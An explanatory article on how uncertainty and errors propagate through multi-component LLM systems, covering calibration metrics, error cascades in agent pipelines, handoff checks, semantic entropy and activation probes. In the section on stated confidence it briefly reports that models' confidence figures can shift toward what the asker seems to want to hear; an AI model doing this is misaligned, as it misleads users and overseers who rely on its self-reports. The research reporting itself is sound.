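# Uncertainty propagation and error detection in multi-component AI systems

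## What does it mean to carry uncertainty through a system with several components?

Uncertainty propagation means carrying uncertainty from the step where it arises to the later steps that depend on it. In artificial intelligence, it matters most in multi-component systems, where several models, tools or data stores pass intermediate results to one another. Many of these systems now use a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from text to produce text, at several points. One model may search a document collection, another may read the search results, and another may write a report or place an order. A stage is a step whose output later steps use as input. A handoff is the passing of a result from one component to the next, and a run is one execution of the system from first input to final result.

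### A four-stage example

A system that answers questions about company accounts might have four components. A retriever finds the relevant filings, and an extractor pulls the cost of goods sold from them. An analyst then computes the change from the previous year, and a writer turns the result into a paragraph.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, describe a case where this goes wrong. The true cost is $63.1 billion, but the figure that enters the system is $71.2 billion. The analyst divides correctly and gets a rise of 8.3%, which the writer then attributes to supply-chain disruption. A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies that the cost was about $65.7 billion the year before, so the true figure is a fall of about 4%. The finished paragraph therefore gives a cause for a rise that, by this calculation, did not happen.

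### Error, uncertainty and where uncertainty comes from

An error is a property of the output itself, so $71.2 billion is wrong whatever anyone believes about it. Uncertainty concerns how likely an output is to be wrong, given the available information. An extractor can read a blurred digit correctly by luck or misread a clean table with high confidence. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two photographs that an image classifier got wrong while giving its labels probabilities of 83% and 88%.

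*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes the field's aim as a model that makes correct predictions and also estimates their error, so that it can in effect answer "I don't know". Valdenegro-Toro's simplest example is a model that learns a sine wave from a limited range of inputs. Outside that range, its predictions go wrong and it reports a wider spread around them.

Uncertainty from lack of knowledge is epistemic, and uncertainty that more knowledge of the same kind would not remove is aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer 50%, just as for the coin, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word (it means head). If the accounting term in a filing rarely appeared in the training data of the extractor's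 model, the model's uncertainty about which row to read is epistemic. If the scan is so poor that a 3 and an 8 look alike, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because training on more scans of that quality would not make the digit readable.

Information theory gives the split an exact form. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Suppose several candidate models remain plausible after training, and average their predictions. Then:

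entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the separate predictions + mutual information between the prediction and the choice of model

The average entropy of the candidate models' predictions is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. The mutual information, which measures how much the candidates disagree, is the epistemic part. If a coin is known to be fair, there is only one candidate, and the full bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. If a coin has two identical faces but we don't know whether they are heads or tails, the averaged prediction is still 50–50, but each candidate model predicts one outcome with certainty. The full bit is then epistemic, and looking at the coin once removes it.

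The formula is hard to apply to an LLM. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a deployed LLM is a single set of parameters. The epistemic term measures disagreement between candidate sets, so with only one set it is always zero, and the formula counts missing knowledge as noise. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as ensembles of versions of one model, each adapted with little compute.

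The categories themselves are also a problem. If the retriever can fetch a cleaner copy of the filing, the blurred digit is no longer irreducible noise. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, accept this for engineering risk. They call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or better models, and aleatory if not. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that the distinction breaks down for LLM agents, which are models that can take actions such as searching or asking the user a question. For an agent, the label can change from one turn to the next. They also find that published definitions contradict each other, using a test case that is essentially the trick coin. When two completely opposed candidates remain, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement, but close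 to zero if it is measured by the number of candidates left.

They still grant that the terms are useful for conveying a rough intention, provided that whoever uses them defines them. In a multi-component system, the terms are probably most useful for working out what action would reduce the uncertainty. Lin and colleagues also connect the type of uncertainty to the action it requires. If a request is ambiguous, the system should ask the user, and if a fact is missing, it should retrieve the fact or defer to someone else. A single overall uncertainty score cannot distinguish these cases.

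Lin and colleagues add three sources of uncertainty that appear once components work together:

- **Tools and environments.** The retriever may return last year's filing, or half of this year's. The system can sometimes repeat the query or try another source, but it cannot easily measure this uncertainty from inside. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, ran conversations in which a second LLM played the user. The probabilities that the agent's model assigned to the user's messages differed markedly from those of the model that had written them.
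- **Earlier stages.** The analyst's local uncertainty, the chance that it errs given correct inputs, is tiny for a single division. Its inherited uncertainty, the chance that its output is wrong because an earlier output was wrong, is as large as the doubt about the extracted figure.
- **Other agents.** Two extractors that run on the same model may misread the same table in the same way. Their agreement is then much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent readers.

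### Measuring whether a confidence score is any good

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency. In the standard example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain (Pavlovic, 2025, *Understanding Model Calibration*).

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this by grouping predictions into bins by confidence. It takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each bin, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions it holds. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)² over all predictions, with no binning. The outcome is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so a confidence of 0.98 gives a squared error of 0.0004 on a correct figure and 0.96 on a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

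AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error ranks as more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct output, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose the extractor pulls out 20 figures and gets 14 right. Here are three ways to attach confidence to all 20, with ECE computed on ten equal bins.

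| Scoring method | Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.7 on all 20 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| Two-level | 0.9 on ten figures (nine right), 0.5 on ten (five right) | 0 | 0.170 | 0.74 |
| Overconfident | 0.98 on the 14 right figures, 0.85 on the six wrong ones | 0.27 | 0.217 | 1.00 |

The constant method is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the figures are right, but it is useless for deciding which six to check. Pavlovic gives the same kind of example with images. A classifier that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of 0 on ten images if seven of them are cats.

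The two-level method has the same ECE as the constant method but is much more useful for finding errors. Someone with time to recheck ten figures would choose the ten scored 0.5 and find five of the six errors. Under the constant method, a random ten would contain three errors on average. The AUROC is the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong figure in which the correct figure scores higher, with ties counted as half. Of the 14 × 6 = 84 pairs, the scores order 45 correctly, tie on 34 and reverse 5, so the AUROC is (45 + 17) / 84 = 0.74.

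The overconfident method has the worst ECE and Brier score, behind even the constant method. But a threshold at 0.9 would stop every wrong answer and no correct ones. The overconfident method is also easier to fix, because past outcomes can show that answers it assigns a confidence of 0.85 are wrong, and a simple remapping can then correct the values. No remapping can make the constant method informative, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

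A decomposition of the Brier score, which Lin and colleagues take from older work on forecasting, explains these results. The score equals a base-rate term, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a reduction for separating easy cases from hard ones. The base-rate term here is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is also the constant method's score. The two-level method gets a reduction of 0.04. The overconfident method gets the full reduction of 0.21, but its inflated numbers add a penalty of 0.217.

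Even as a measure of calibration alone, ECE depends on the number of bins. With five bins instead of ten, both of the overconfident method's scores fall into one bin, and its ECE drops from 0.27 to 0.24 although the extractor has not changed. Pavlovic lists this sensitivity among the most common complaints about ECE, which researchers still use widely.

Real systems are far from the bottom row of the table. Oh and colleagues tested three common confidence scores on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with two LLMs as agents. The scores predicted whether a whole run would fail with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.69. Some of these values are based on few failures, because one of the models completed about 97% of its telecom tasks. Even so, none of the scores came close to separating the failed runs from the successful ones.

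### Four tasks and three levels

In statistics, propagating uncertainty usually means computing the uncertainty of a result from the uncertainty of its inputs. If the extracted cost could be off by $1 billion either way, the analyst's growth rate could be off by about 1.5 percentage points. The analyst can only do this calculation if it receives the $1 billion margin of error in a form it can use, and in a chain of LLMs it often does not. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, for example, each component gets only the text that the previous one wrote.

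*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses "propagation" more broadly. It defines an uncertainty signal as any recorded quantity or remark that a later component or person treats as evidence of doubt, and it distinguishes four tasks. Estimation produces a signal, calibration corrects its size against what happened, and communication makes it understandable to a person. Propagation transmits the signal across boundaries where its scope, its form, its user or the decision it serves changes. A team can do the first three well and still have a system in which the extractor's uncertainty signal never reaches the analyst.

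Xia and colleagues then sort the research into three levels by where the signal is used: within one request to a model, between the technical components of a system, and among people and institutions outside it. In their example, a staff member asks a procurement policy assistant whether a contractor can have an exception for a laptop purchase under the travel budget policy. The retriever returns passages that cover employees but have little on contractors. The system records this thin coverage and uses it to decide whether to search again, which is a use between components. While the model drafts an answer, it produces an internal confidence signal, which stays within one request as long as nothing outside the model acts on it. The system then stores the confidence in a form that other components can read, and uses it to decide whether to answer, abstain or escalate.

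If support stays weak, the staff member sees a warning that the policy coverage looks incomplete and that a person should review the case. After many such cases, a governance record may note that questions about contractors often need escalation. The doubt is first about a draft, then about whether there is enough information to decide, and finally about the conditions under which the system should operate.

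For this reason Xia and colleagues describe a signal by its value and also by what it is about, which decision it serves, where it is available, whose uncertainty it expresses and who uses it. In the accounts example, a bare 0.6 beside "$71.2 billion" could refer to the reading of the digits, the choice of row or the choice of filing, and each of those calls for a different check.

The scheme is descriptive and does not formally establish when a signal stays calibrated after several such crossings. The researchers who proposed it find that work is most developed within single requests, moderately developed between components, and least developed on people and institutions, where the consequences are most direct. The higher levels also depend on the lower ones, because governance cannot restore a signal that the system lost between two components.

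### When the system acts before the end

A confidence score on the final answer is enough when a person reads the answer and then decides what to do. But many agents act before they give a final answer. Oh and colleagues mention costly bookings, database changes and irreversible commands. Their main example is an agent that books flights. A low score on its confirmation message would come after the payment, so the agent has to resolve uncertainty about dates, budget or layovers before it makes the reservation.

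Oh and colleagues stress that an agent can reduce uncertainty during a run by asking the user or querying a database, and that most existing methods for multi-step confidence leave this out. If the analyst's growth figure automatically triggers an order to a supplier, it is best to recheck the filing before the order goes out.

According to Lin and colleagues, a running system needs to estimate its reliability during the run and how much an intervention at that point would improve the outcome. Two runs can be equally likely to fail but differ in how much an intervention would help. In one, rechecking the filing would quickly settle the doubtful figure. In the other, the filing is missing from the collection, so repeating the extraction would not improve the figure.

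## How do errors spread and change as they pass from stage to stage?

An error can pass through a system unchanged, but it often changes form because each component transforms what it receives. In the accounts example, a false cost becomes a false growth rate, which becomes a sentence about supply chains. Singh and Pawar measured how much harder these changes make the error to find, and tested whether checks along the way can stop it.

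### From a figure to a sentence

Singh and Pawar's pipeline has a researcher that extracts figures from company filings, an analyst that computes changes and ratios, a writer that produces a report of 300–500 words, and a reviewer that checks the report for internal consistency. Only the researcher has access to the filings. They ran the pipeline on 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of financial questions with expert answers. After the researcher's step, they altered two or three numbers per question, 346 in all. They shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 percentage points.

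They then looked for the false figures after every stage in two ways. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the judge, flagged suspicious claims using only the text. A simple program, the matcher, compared the numbers with the correct ones.

| Text after | Judge found | Matcher found | At least one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
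| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The analyst stage adds the most difficulty to checking for errors. Anyone with the filing can look up "$71.2 billion", but to check "a rise of 8.3%" they must first work out which two figures it was calculated from. The writer then uses the rise in an explanation that sounds reasonable whether or not the rise happened. The reviewer mostly edits, so it adds little further difficulty.

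Part of the decline may have occurred because the writer left some false figures out of the report, so they were counted as undetected when they were no longer there to find. When Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline without checks on another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 60.7% of the false figures were still in the final report. But a growth rate computed from a false figure can stay in the report after the figure itself is gone, and counting only the surviving figures would miss that error.

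Singh and Pawar also overstate how regular the process is. The two methods together detected 97.7% of the false figures after the first stage and missed about eight, though Singh and Pawar write that every one was detectable there. They also call the loss of detectability nearly irreversible, though 23 figures that had become undetectable were detectable again at a later stage.

The agents in this first experiment ran on GPT-4o-mini, which, like GPT-4o, dates from 2024. Singh and Pawar tried four other models as judges of the researcher's output, where errors are easiest to see. Detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B, a model from 2026. The Qwen model caught 98% of the altered percentages but missed about one in seven of the altered dollar amounts. A cost that is 15% too high is still plausible for a large company, and a better model can't detect the error without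 the filing or some memory of it. These rates don't account for false alarms, so a judge that flagged every number would score 100%.

### What checks at each handoff achieved

The study compared three versions of the Gemini pipeline. With no checks, 60.7% of the false figures reached the final report, compared with 58.4% with one check at the end and 16.2% with gates, which are checks at each handoff. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of checks matters more than whether a system has them.

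The experiment can't isolate the effect of timing, because the gates and the end check also differed in what they could do. A gate attached a correction for the next agent to use, while the end check could only report an error because no agent came after it. Its error survival rate was therefore bound to stay close to that of the unchecked pipeline. In the first experiment, the matcher still found 67.1% of the false figures after the last stage, so a final check that could rewrite the report might have removed many of them. A fair test would let both arrangements correct errors and vary only the position of the check.

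The gates also compared each number with known correct values, and only one of their 266 interventions rejected a correct figure. Without those values, a gate in ordinary use would have to find the right filing and row itself, a task the researcher may have just got wrong.

The figures for each stage give a more detailed picture of what the gates did.

| Text after | False figures still present, no checks | False figures still present, with gates | Flagged by the gate that follows |
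|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 96.8% | 75.4% |
| Analyst | 92.2% | 70.2% | 51.7% |
| Writer | 65.9% | 24.6% | 10.7% |
| Reviewer | 60.7% | 16.2% | (no gate) |

All these percentages are shares of the original 346 false figures. The gate after the researcher flagged 261 figures, and the other two gates together added only five new ones. Singh and Pawar infer that a system should invest in the first gate, which they consider more valuable than the other two combined. But 70.2% of the false figures were still in the analyst's text after that gate. The advantage over the unchecked pipeline was 22 percentage points at that stage and 41 after the writer, so about half of the benefit appeared only after the second gate, which mostly flagged the same figures again. An agent may need a second warning before it drops a false figure, although some of the analyst's texts may have mentioned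 a false number only to reject it.

Singh and Pawar also estimate the share of errors that get past every gate by multiplying the gates' miss rates: 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%. They compare this with the 16.2% that survived and attribute the difference to reformatted numbers. The proper comparison is with the 23.1% that passed every gate. Miss rates can be multiplied this way only if the misses are independent, and here they clearly were not. Of the 85 figures that the first gate missed, the later gates caught five, whereas independent gates would have caught about 48. A number written in a form that the matcher can't parse at one handoff is probably just as hard to parse at the next.

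Another reason the 89.3% miss rate at the last gate is misleading is that only 24.6% of the false figures were still in the text by then, so the gate could hardly have flagged more than that. If every figure it flagged was still present, it caught about 43% of the false figures that remained.

Flagging a figure didn't always lead to its correction. In 87 of the 266 cases, the next agent dropped the false number without putting in the correct one, leaving a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar count 54.0% of the false figures as corrected with gates and 26.6% with no checks, so some would have been corrected anyway. Still, 68.6% of the gated reports contained none of the false figures, compared with 20.0% of those with the end check. Checking against reliable references between stages clearly helps, but how much of the benefit comes from checking early is still unknown.

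### Why later components accept earlier errors

In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, the later agents didn't have the filings, so they had little basis for spotting errors. But access to the evidence doesn't necessarily stop errors from spreading. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) studies a single handoff in which the receiving agent has enough evidence to correct the sender. Receivers still moved towards the sender's specific wrong answer. When they reasoned step by step, they cited the correct evidence and then adopted the sender's conclusion anyway. Giving the analyst the filing might therefore help less than one would hope.

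Models are also affected by their own earlier mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to words. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and most models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn.

A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have a below 50% chance of a flawless run after 69 turns. For Qwen3-32B, the best performer in this test, the chance fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. The growing text could have caused this, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong. They then measured accuracy on turn 100, counting an update as correct if it followed from the previous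 total.

Some of the decline in accuracy came from length alone, but this part nearly disappeared in the largest models. With an error-free history, models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect on turn 100. But the more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Using a larger model did not remove it. This may happen because LLMs learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

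This complicates the split between local and inherited uncertainty. A test on clean inputs can measure a stage's local uncertainty, but a model working in a context that already contains errors may make fresh mistakes at a higher rate than in that test, on top of those it inherits. Sinha and colleagues tested single models reading their own history, so their experiment doesn't show whether the same happens when several agents write to one shared log.

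Reasoning models, which write out intermediate thoughts before they answer, behaved differently. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 was equally accurate on turn 100 whether all of its earlier answers were wrong or none were. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to complete the task rather than produce a likely continuation, or that the model may approach each turn afresh because the system deletes its thoughts from earlier turns. In either case, the benefit is limited to new errors, so a running total that is already wrong stays wrong even if the model adds the next number correctly.

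Other remedies helped less. Telling the models to recheck their total on every turn helped Google's Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context, and their accuracy collapsed sooner. Taking a majority vote over many answers barely helped. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked well, but this task suits that approach unusually well because the last total contains everything the model needs. The same approach would hurt an analyst that needs to remember which filing a figure came from.

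### What goes wrong in ordinary failures

These experiments planted the errors. To learn how often errors spread without such help, researchers have collected failed runs and labelled what went wrong.

The most widely used scheme is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They analysed 1,642 runs of systems built with seven multi-agent frameworks and models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Human experts identified 14 failure modes in a smaller set of runs, and an LLM then used them to classify the rest. The modes fall into three groups. Flaws in the system's design, such as agents that repeat steps or fail to stop when they should, made up about 44% of the failures. Misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input, made up about 32%, and missing or faulty verification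 about 24%.

Passing on a false fact at a handoff is therefore only one way for such a system to fail. But the frequency of a failure mode doesn't show how much harm it does. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents often succeeded despite repeating steps, and step repetition appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. Agents that approved a wrong result usually failed. This error, incorrect verification, appeared in 66% of failed runs and only 14% of successful ones, and it showed the largest gap for the other two models as well.

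MAST also reflects the systems it was derived from. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), three of the 14 modes, including step repetition, don't arise when each agent keeps a private context. Other failures appear instead, such as an agent never discovering that another has a capability the task needs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types, and finds that a sample of 50 runs is enough to reveal all the broad categories. Misread evidence and poor information sharing are among the rarest of the 26 types. This suggests that errors like the one in the accounts example are uncommon, unless labellers overlook them for the same reason that the agents did.

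Error labels can be unreliable. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finish without any visible error signal, and that LLM judges given the same material can disagree about the cause. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a test in which a travel-booking agent received the wrong destination. When other agents pointed out the mistake, the judge counted their warnings as false statements because they mentioned the wrong destination. Any measure of spread that only looks for the false value in later text can make the same mistake and record a successful detection as further spread.

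None of these counts shows how one error leads to another. *AgentDebug* (Kunlun Zhu and colleagues, first released in 2025) comes closer. It classifies errors by where they occur: memory, reflection on past steps, planning, action, or the system around the agent. The researchers annotated failed runs from benchmarks for simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), general assistant questions (GAIA) and online shopping (WebShop). They describe cascades in which a single root error distorts later decisions. Their debugging method looks for that root error and gives the agent feedback on it. This raised task success by 26% in relative terms, which would take a 50% success rate to 63%, so many failures remained.

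Sinha and colleagues searched the same annotations for signs of self-conditioning, such as an agent misjudging its progress because of its own earlier outputs. They estimate that about 20% of the GAIA failures, 33% of the WebShop failures and 48% of the ALFWorld failures resemble it. These estimates are rough because they depend on interpreting other people's notes, and the researchers warn that judging whether a step in such tasks is correct is subjective.

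Errors can also spread by blocking later work. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) traced why agents failed to meet software project requirements. Only 5.6% of the failures came directly from a technical problem the model couldn't solve, but these may have blocked or invalidated a further 21% of the requirements, because other parts of the software depended on them.

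### Does the arrangement of agents matter?

If errors pass from agent to agent through handoffs, a system's layout should affect how far they spread. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four multi-agent layouts. In the independent layout, agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised layout, an orchestrator hands out tasks and checks the results. In the decentralised layout, the agents debate, and the hybrid layout combines an orchestrator with direct exchanges between agents. The study covers 260 combinations of layout, benchmark and model, with models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

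Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised ones only 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra computational work comes from failures of coordination. They don't mean 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible because the single agent already failed more than half of the tasks. For failed tasks, Kim and colleagues put the ratio at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Overall, the single agent succeeded on 46.6% of tasks, the centralised layout on 46.3% and the independent one on 37.0%. The centralised layout therefore failed 1.01 times as often as the single agent, and the independent one 1.18 times as often.

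In their statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect on success once other properties of the layouts were included (p = 0.66). This is weak evidence either way, because each layout has a single amplification value for all benchmarks. That leaves only five values, and their effect is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between the layouts.

The direct count of factual errors is more informative. Layouts in which agents check each other's work, or an orchestrator checks it, produced 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent on average, and 31.4% fewer on the financial benchmark, where numbers are easy to compare. The independent layout produced 4.6% more than a single agent. More communication did not always help. Numerical drift, where rounding and unit mistakes add up to a deviation of more than 5%, affected 18.3% of cases with an orchestrator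 or a debate and 26.4% in the hybrid layout, a higher rate than for a single agent.

The type of task mattered more than any of this. On the financial benchmark, success rose from 34.9% with one agent to 63.1% with the centralised layout, because separate agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel. On a planning task set in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every multi-agent layout did worse than a single agent.

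Cross-checking can also remove the right answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised each other's forecasts and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

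### When later stages repair errors

A later component can correct an error, and *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) measures how often this happens. The study used mathematics and science questions in a five-round debate among three agents and with a single agent told to review its own answer. It split correction into two steps: the agent must change the answer it received, and the new answer must be right.

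In debate, agents changed an answer from 1.3% of the time (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 21% of the time (GPT-4.1), depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. The new answer was wrong in 53–94% of these revisions and corrected an error in the other 6–47%. Most of the bad revisions replaced one wrong answer with another. By the researchers' count, agents overturned a correct answer in fewer than 2% of revisions.

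The net effect of debate depended on the model and the questions. On competition mathematics, debate raised GPT-4.1's score from 36.7% to 45.2%. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini's score rose from 68.6% to 74.1%, while GPT-4.1's did not change. The small Llama 3.2 1B fell from 42% to 33% on school mathematics, a larger drop than the reported rate of overturned answers can explain. Nilayam and colleagues turned Gemini's thinking off, so its results don't show how well it corrects errors when it reasons at length.

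These results suggest measuring how each agent responds to an error and using that to predict how the whole system will behave. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, using three Qwen models, the largest being Qwen3.5-122B, in six kinds of workflow. They run each question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and an LLM scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the runs. They use these scores to estimate how strongly each agent passes on a disturbance.

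In a simple chain, the share of a disturbance that reaches the end is estimated by multiplying the shares that each stage passes on. If the extractor passes on 0.9 of a disturbance, the analyst 0.6 and the writer 0.5, then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27 of it reaches the report. If an error can take several routes to the end, their contributions add up. The full method uses matrices instead of single numbers because one type of error can turn into another. For example, an irrelevant passage in the input may lead to an invented fact in the output.

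Predictions built this way ranked the test conditions by how strongly errors affected the final output, with a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured order (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. So measurements on single agents can be used to predict fairly well how much errors change a whole system's final text, at least for these models and for question answering. The amount of change is different from the chance that the answer is wrong, which these measurements don't predict.

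Yu and colleagues also used their measurements to pick the agent whose work had deteriorated most beyond what it inherited from earlier agents, and gave that agent retrieved documents. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points over the same system without retrieval, while the amount of text processed rose by 16%. Because the baseline had no retrieval, the gain combines the benefit of the documents with that of choosing the right agent to receive them.

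## How can a model tell that its own output is weak?

The gates in Singh and Pawar's pipeline compared each figure with a known correct value. In ordinary use those values aren't available, so the first sign of a problem often has to come from the component that produced the output. For an LLM, there are four kinds of sign: the probabilities it assigned to its own words, the confidence it states when asked, the disagreement among its repeated answers, and patterns in its internal activations. Lin and colleagues compare the access each one requires and how much computation it takes relative to producing a single answer.

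| Signal | Access needed | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | Output probabilities | About one answer |
| Stated confidence | Text only | About one answer |
| Disagreement among answers | Text only | One answer per sample, often 5–10 |
| Probe | Internal activations | About one answer, once trained |

Many commercial models return only text, which rules out probes and sometimes word probabilities as well.

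### Word probabilities

An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the extractor writes "$71.2 billion" after giving "71" a probability of 0.5 and "63" almost as much, the system has a useful warning without extra computation.

The product of the token probabilities falls as an answer gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60, and forty give 0.13, so a long answer looks doubtful even if each of its tokens is as safe as those in a short one. Researchers therefore often average over the tokens, usually with the geometric mean. But averaging can hide a single doubtful token, which may be the only one that matters, such as a digit in a financial report. A sentence with nineteen tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.5 averages 0.957, which is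 higher than the average for a sentence with every token at 0.95.

Word probabilities also mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the phrasing. A model that is sure of the capital of France may still divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". One way to separate them is to show the model the question with its proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and measure the probability it gives to the word "True", known as P(True). This is still a word probability, but it reflects the model's judgement of the answer rather than its choice of wording.

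### Stated confidence

The easiest method is to ask the model how sure it is. This works with any model and at every stage, but the numbers are often poor. Lin and colleagues report that models tend to give high, round figures and hedge less than people do, and that training with reward models, which score answers by learned human preferences, may strengthen this tendency. The figure also depends on how the request is worded and can shift towards what the asker seems to want to hear.

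A model generates its stated confidence the same way it generates the rest of its text. Lin and colleagues compare this to research on explanations, which found that a model could write a plausible justification that left out something that had swayed its answer. Similarly, a stated confidence may be right on average without reflecting the model's internal state on the case at hand. The constant 0.7 in the earlier table of scoring methods had the same weakness.

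### Disagreement among repeated answers

A model that is guessing will probably give a different answer when asked again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this to measure how widely a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. In their example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes answered correctly (KRAS G12C) and sometimes incorrectly (KRAS G12D), although the instructions were identical.

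The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, typically ten, with enough randomness for them to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge.
3. Treat each group's share of the answers as its probability, and compute the entropy.

Suppose the extractor answers the question about the cost of goods sold ten times. Seven answers mean $63.1 billion, in various wordings, two mean $71.2 billion, and one says that the filing gives no figure. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so:

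semantic entropy = −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.36 + 0.46 + 0.33 ≈ 1.16 bits

Ten answers with the same meaning would have an entropy of 0 bits, and ten with different meanings would have 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples. Without grouping by meaning, ten different wordings of $63.1 billion would also give 3.32 bits, making consistent answers look like random guesses.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of tasks and models, with questions on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and arithmetic. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for P(True). The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all small or old by now, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size.

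The grouping can go wrong when one answer is more specific than another. A model dated the launch of a television service once to "1998" and twice to "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged the answer as uncertain. An extractor that alternates between "$63.1 billion" and "about $63 billion" could cause the same false alarm.

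Actions are harder to group than statements. Lin and colleagues point out that different database queries may return the same result, and that the same tool call may return different results once the environment has changed. Anyone who applies semantic entropy to actions has to define, for each task, when two actions count as the same.

### Training a probe

A probe replaces the extra samples with a reading of the model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally on its way to each token. At each layer of the network, the model represents each token as a long list of such numbers, called a hidden state. In the Qwen2.5 models that *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses, the list has between 2,048 and 5,120 entries. A linear probe multiplies every entry by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

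probability of error = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

To train the probe, researchers run the model on many questions, save a hidden state for each output, and label each output as right or wrong. They then adjust *w* and *b* until the formula gives high values for wrong outputs and low values for right ones. This is logistic regression, and it leaves the language model unchanged. Researchers also choose which layer and token to read the hidden state from. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes reading it just before the answer begins from reading it after the model has processed the answer. The early reading could let a system send a question elsewhere before generating an answer.

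Producing the labels is the most demanding part of training a probe. If a question has a known answer, a program can label the model's answer by comparing it with the known one. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoided the need for known answers. They sampled ten answers per question, computed the semantic entropy, and labelled each question as high or low entropy. They then trained the probe to predict that label from the hidden state of a single answer, so repeated sampling was needed only for training.

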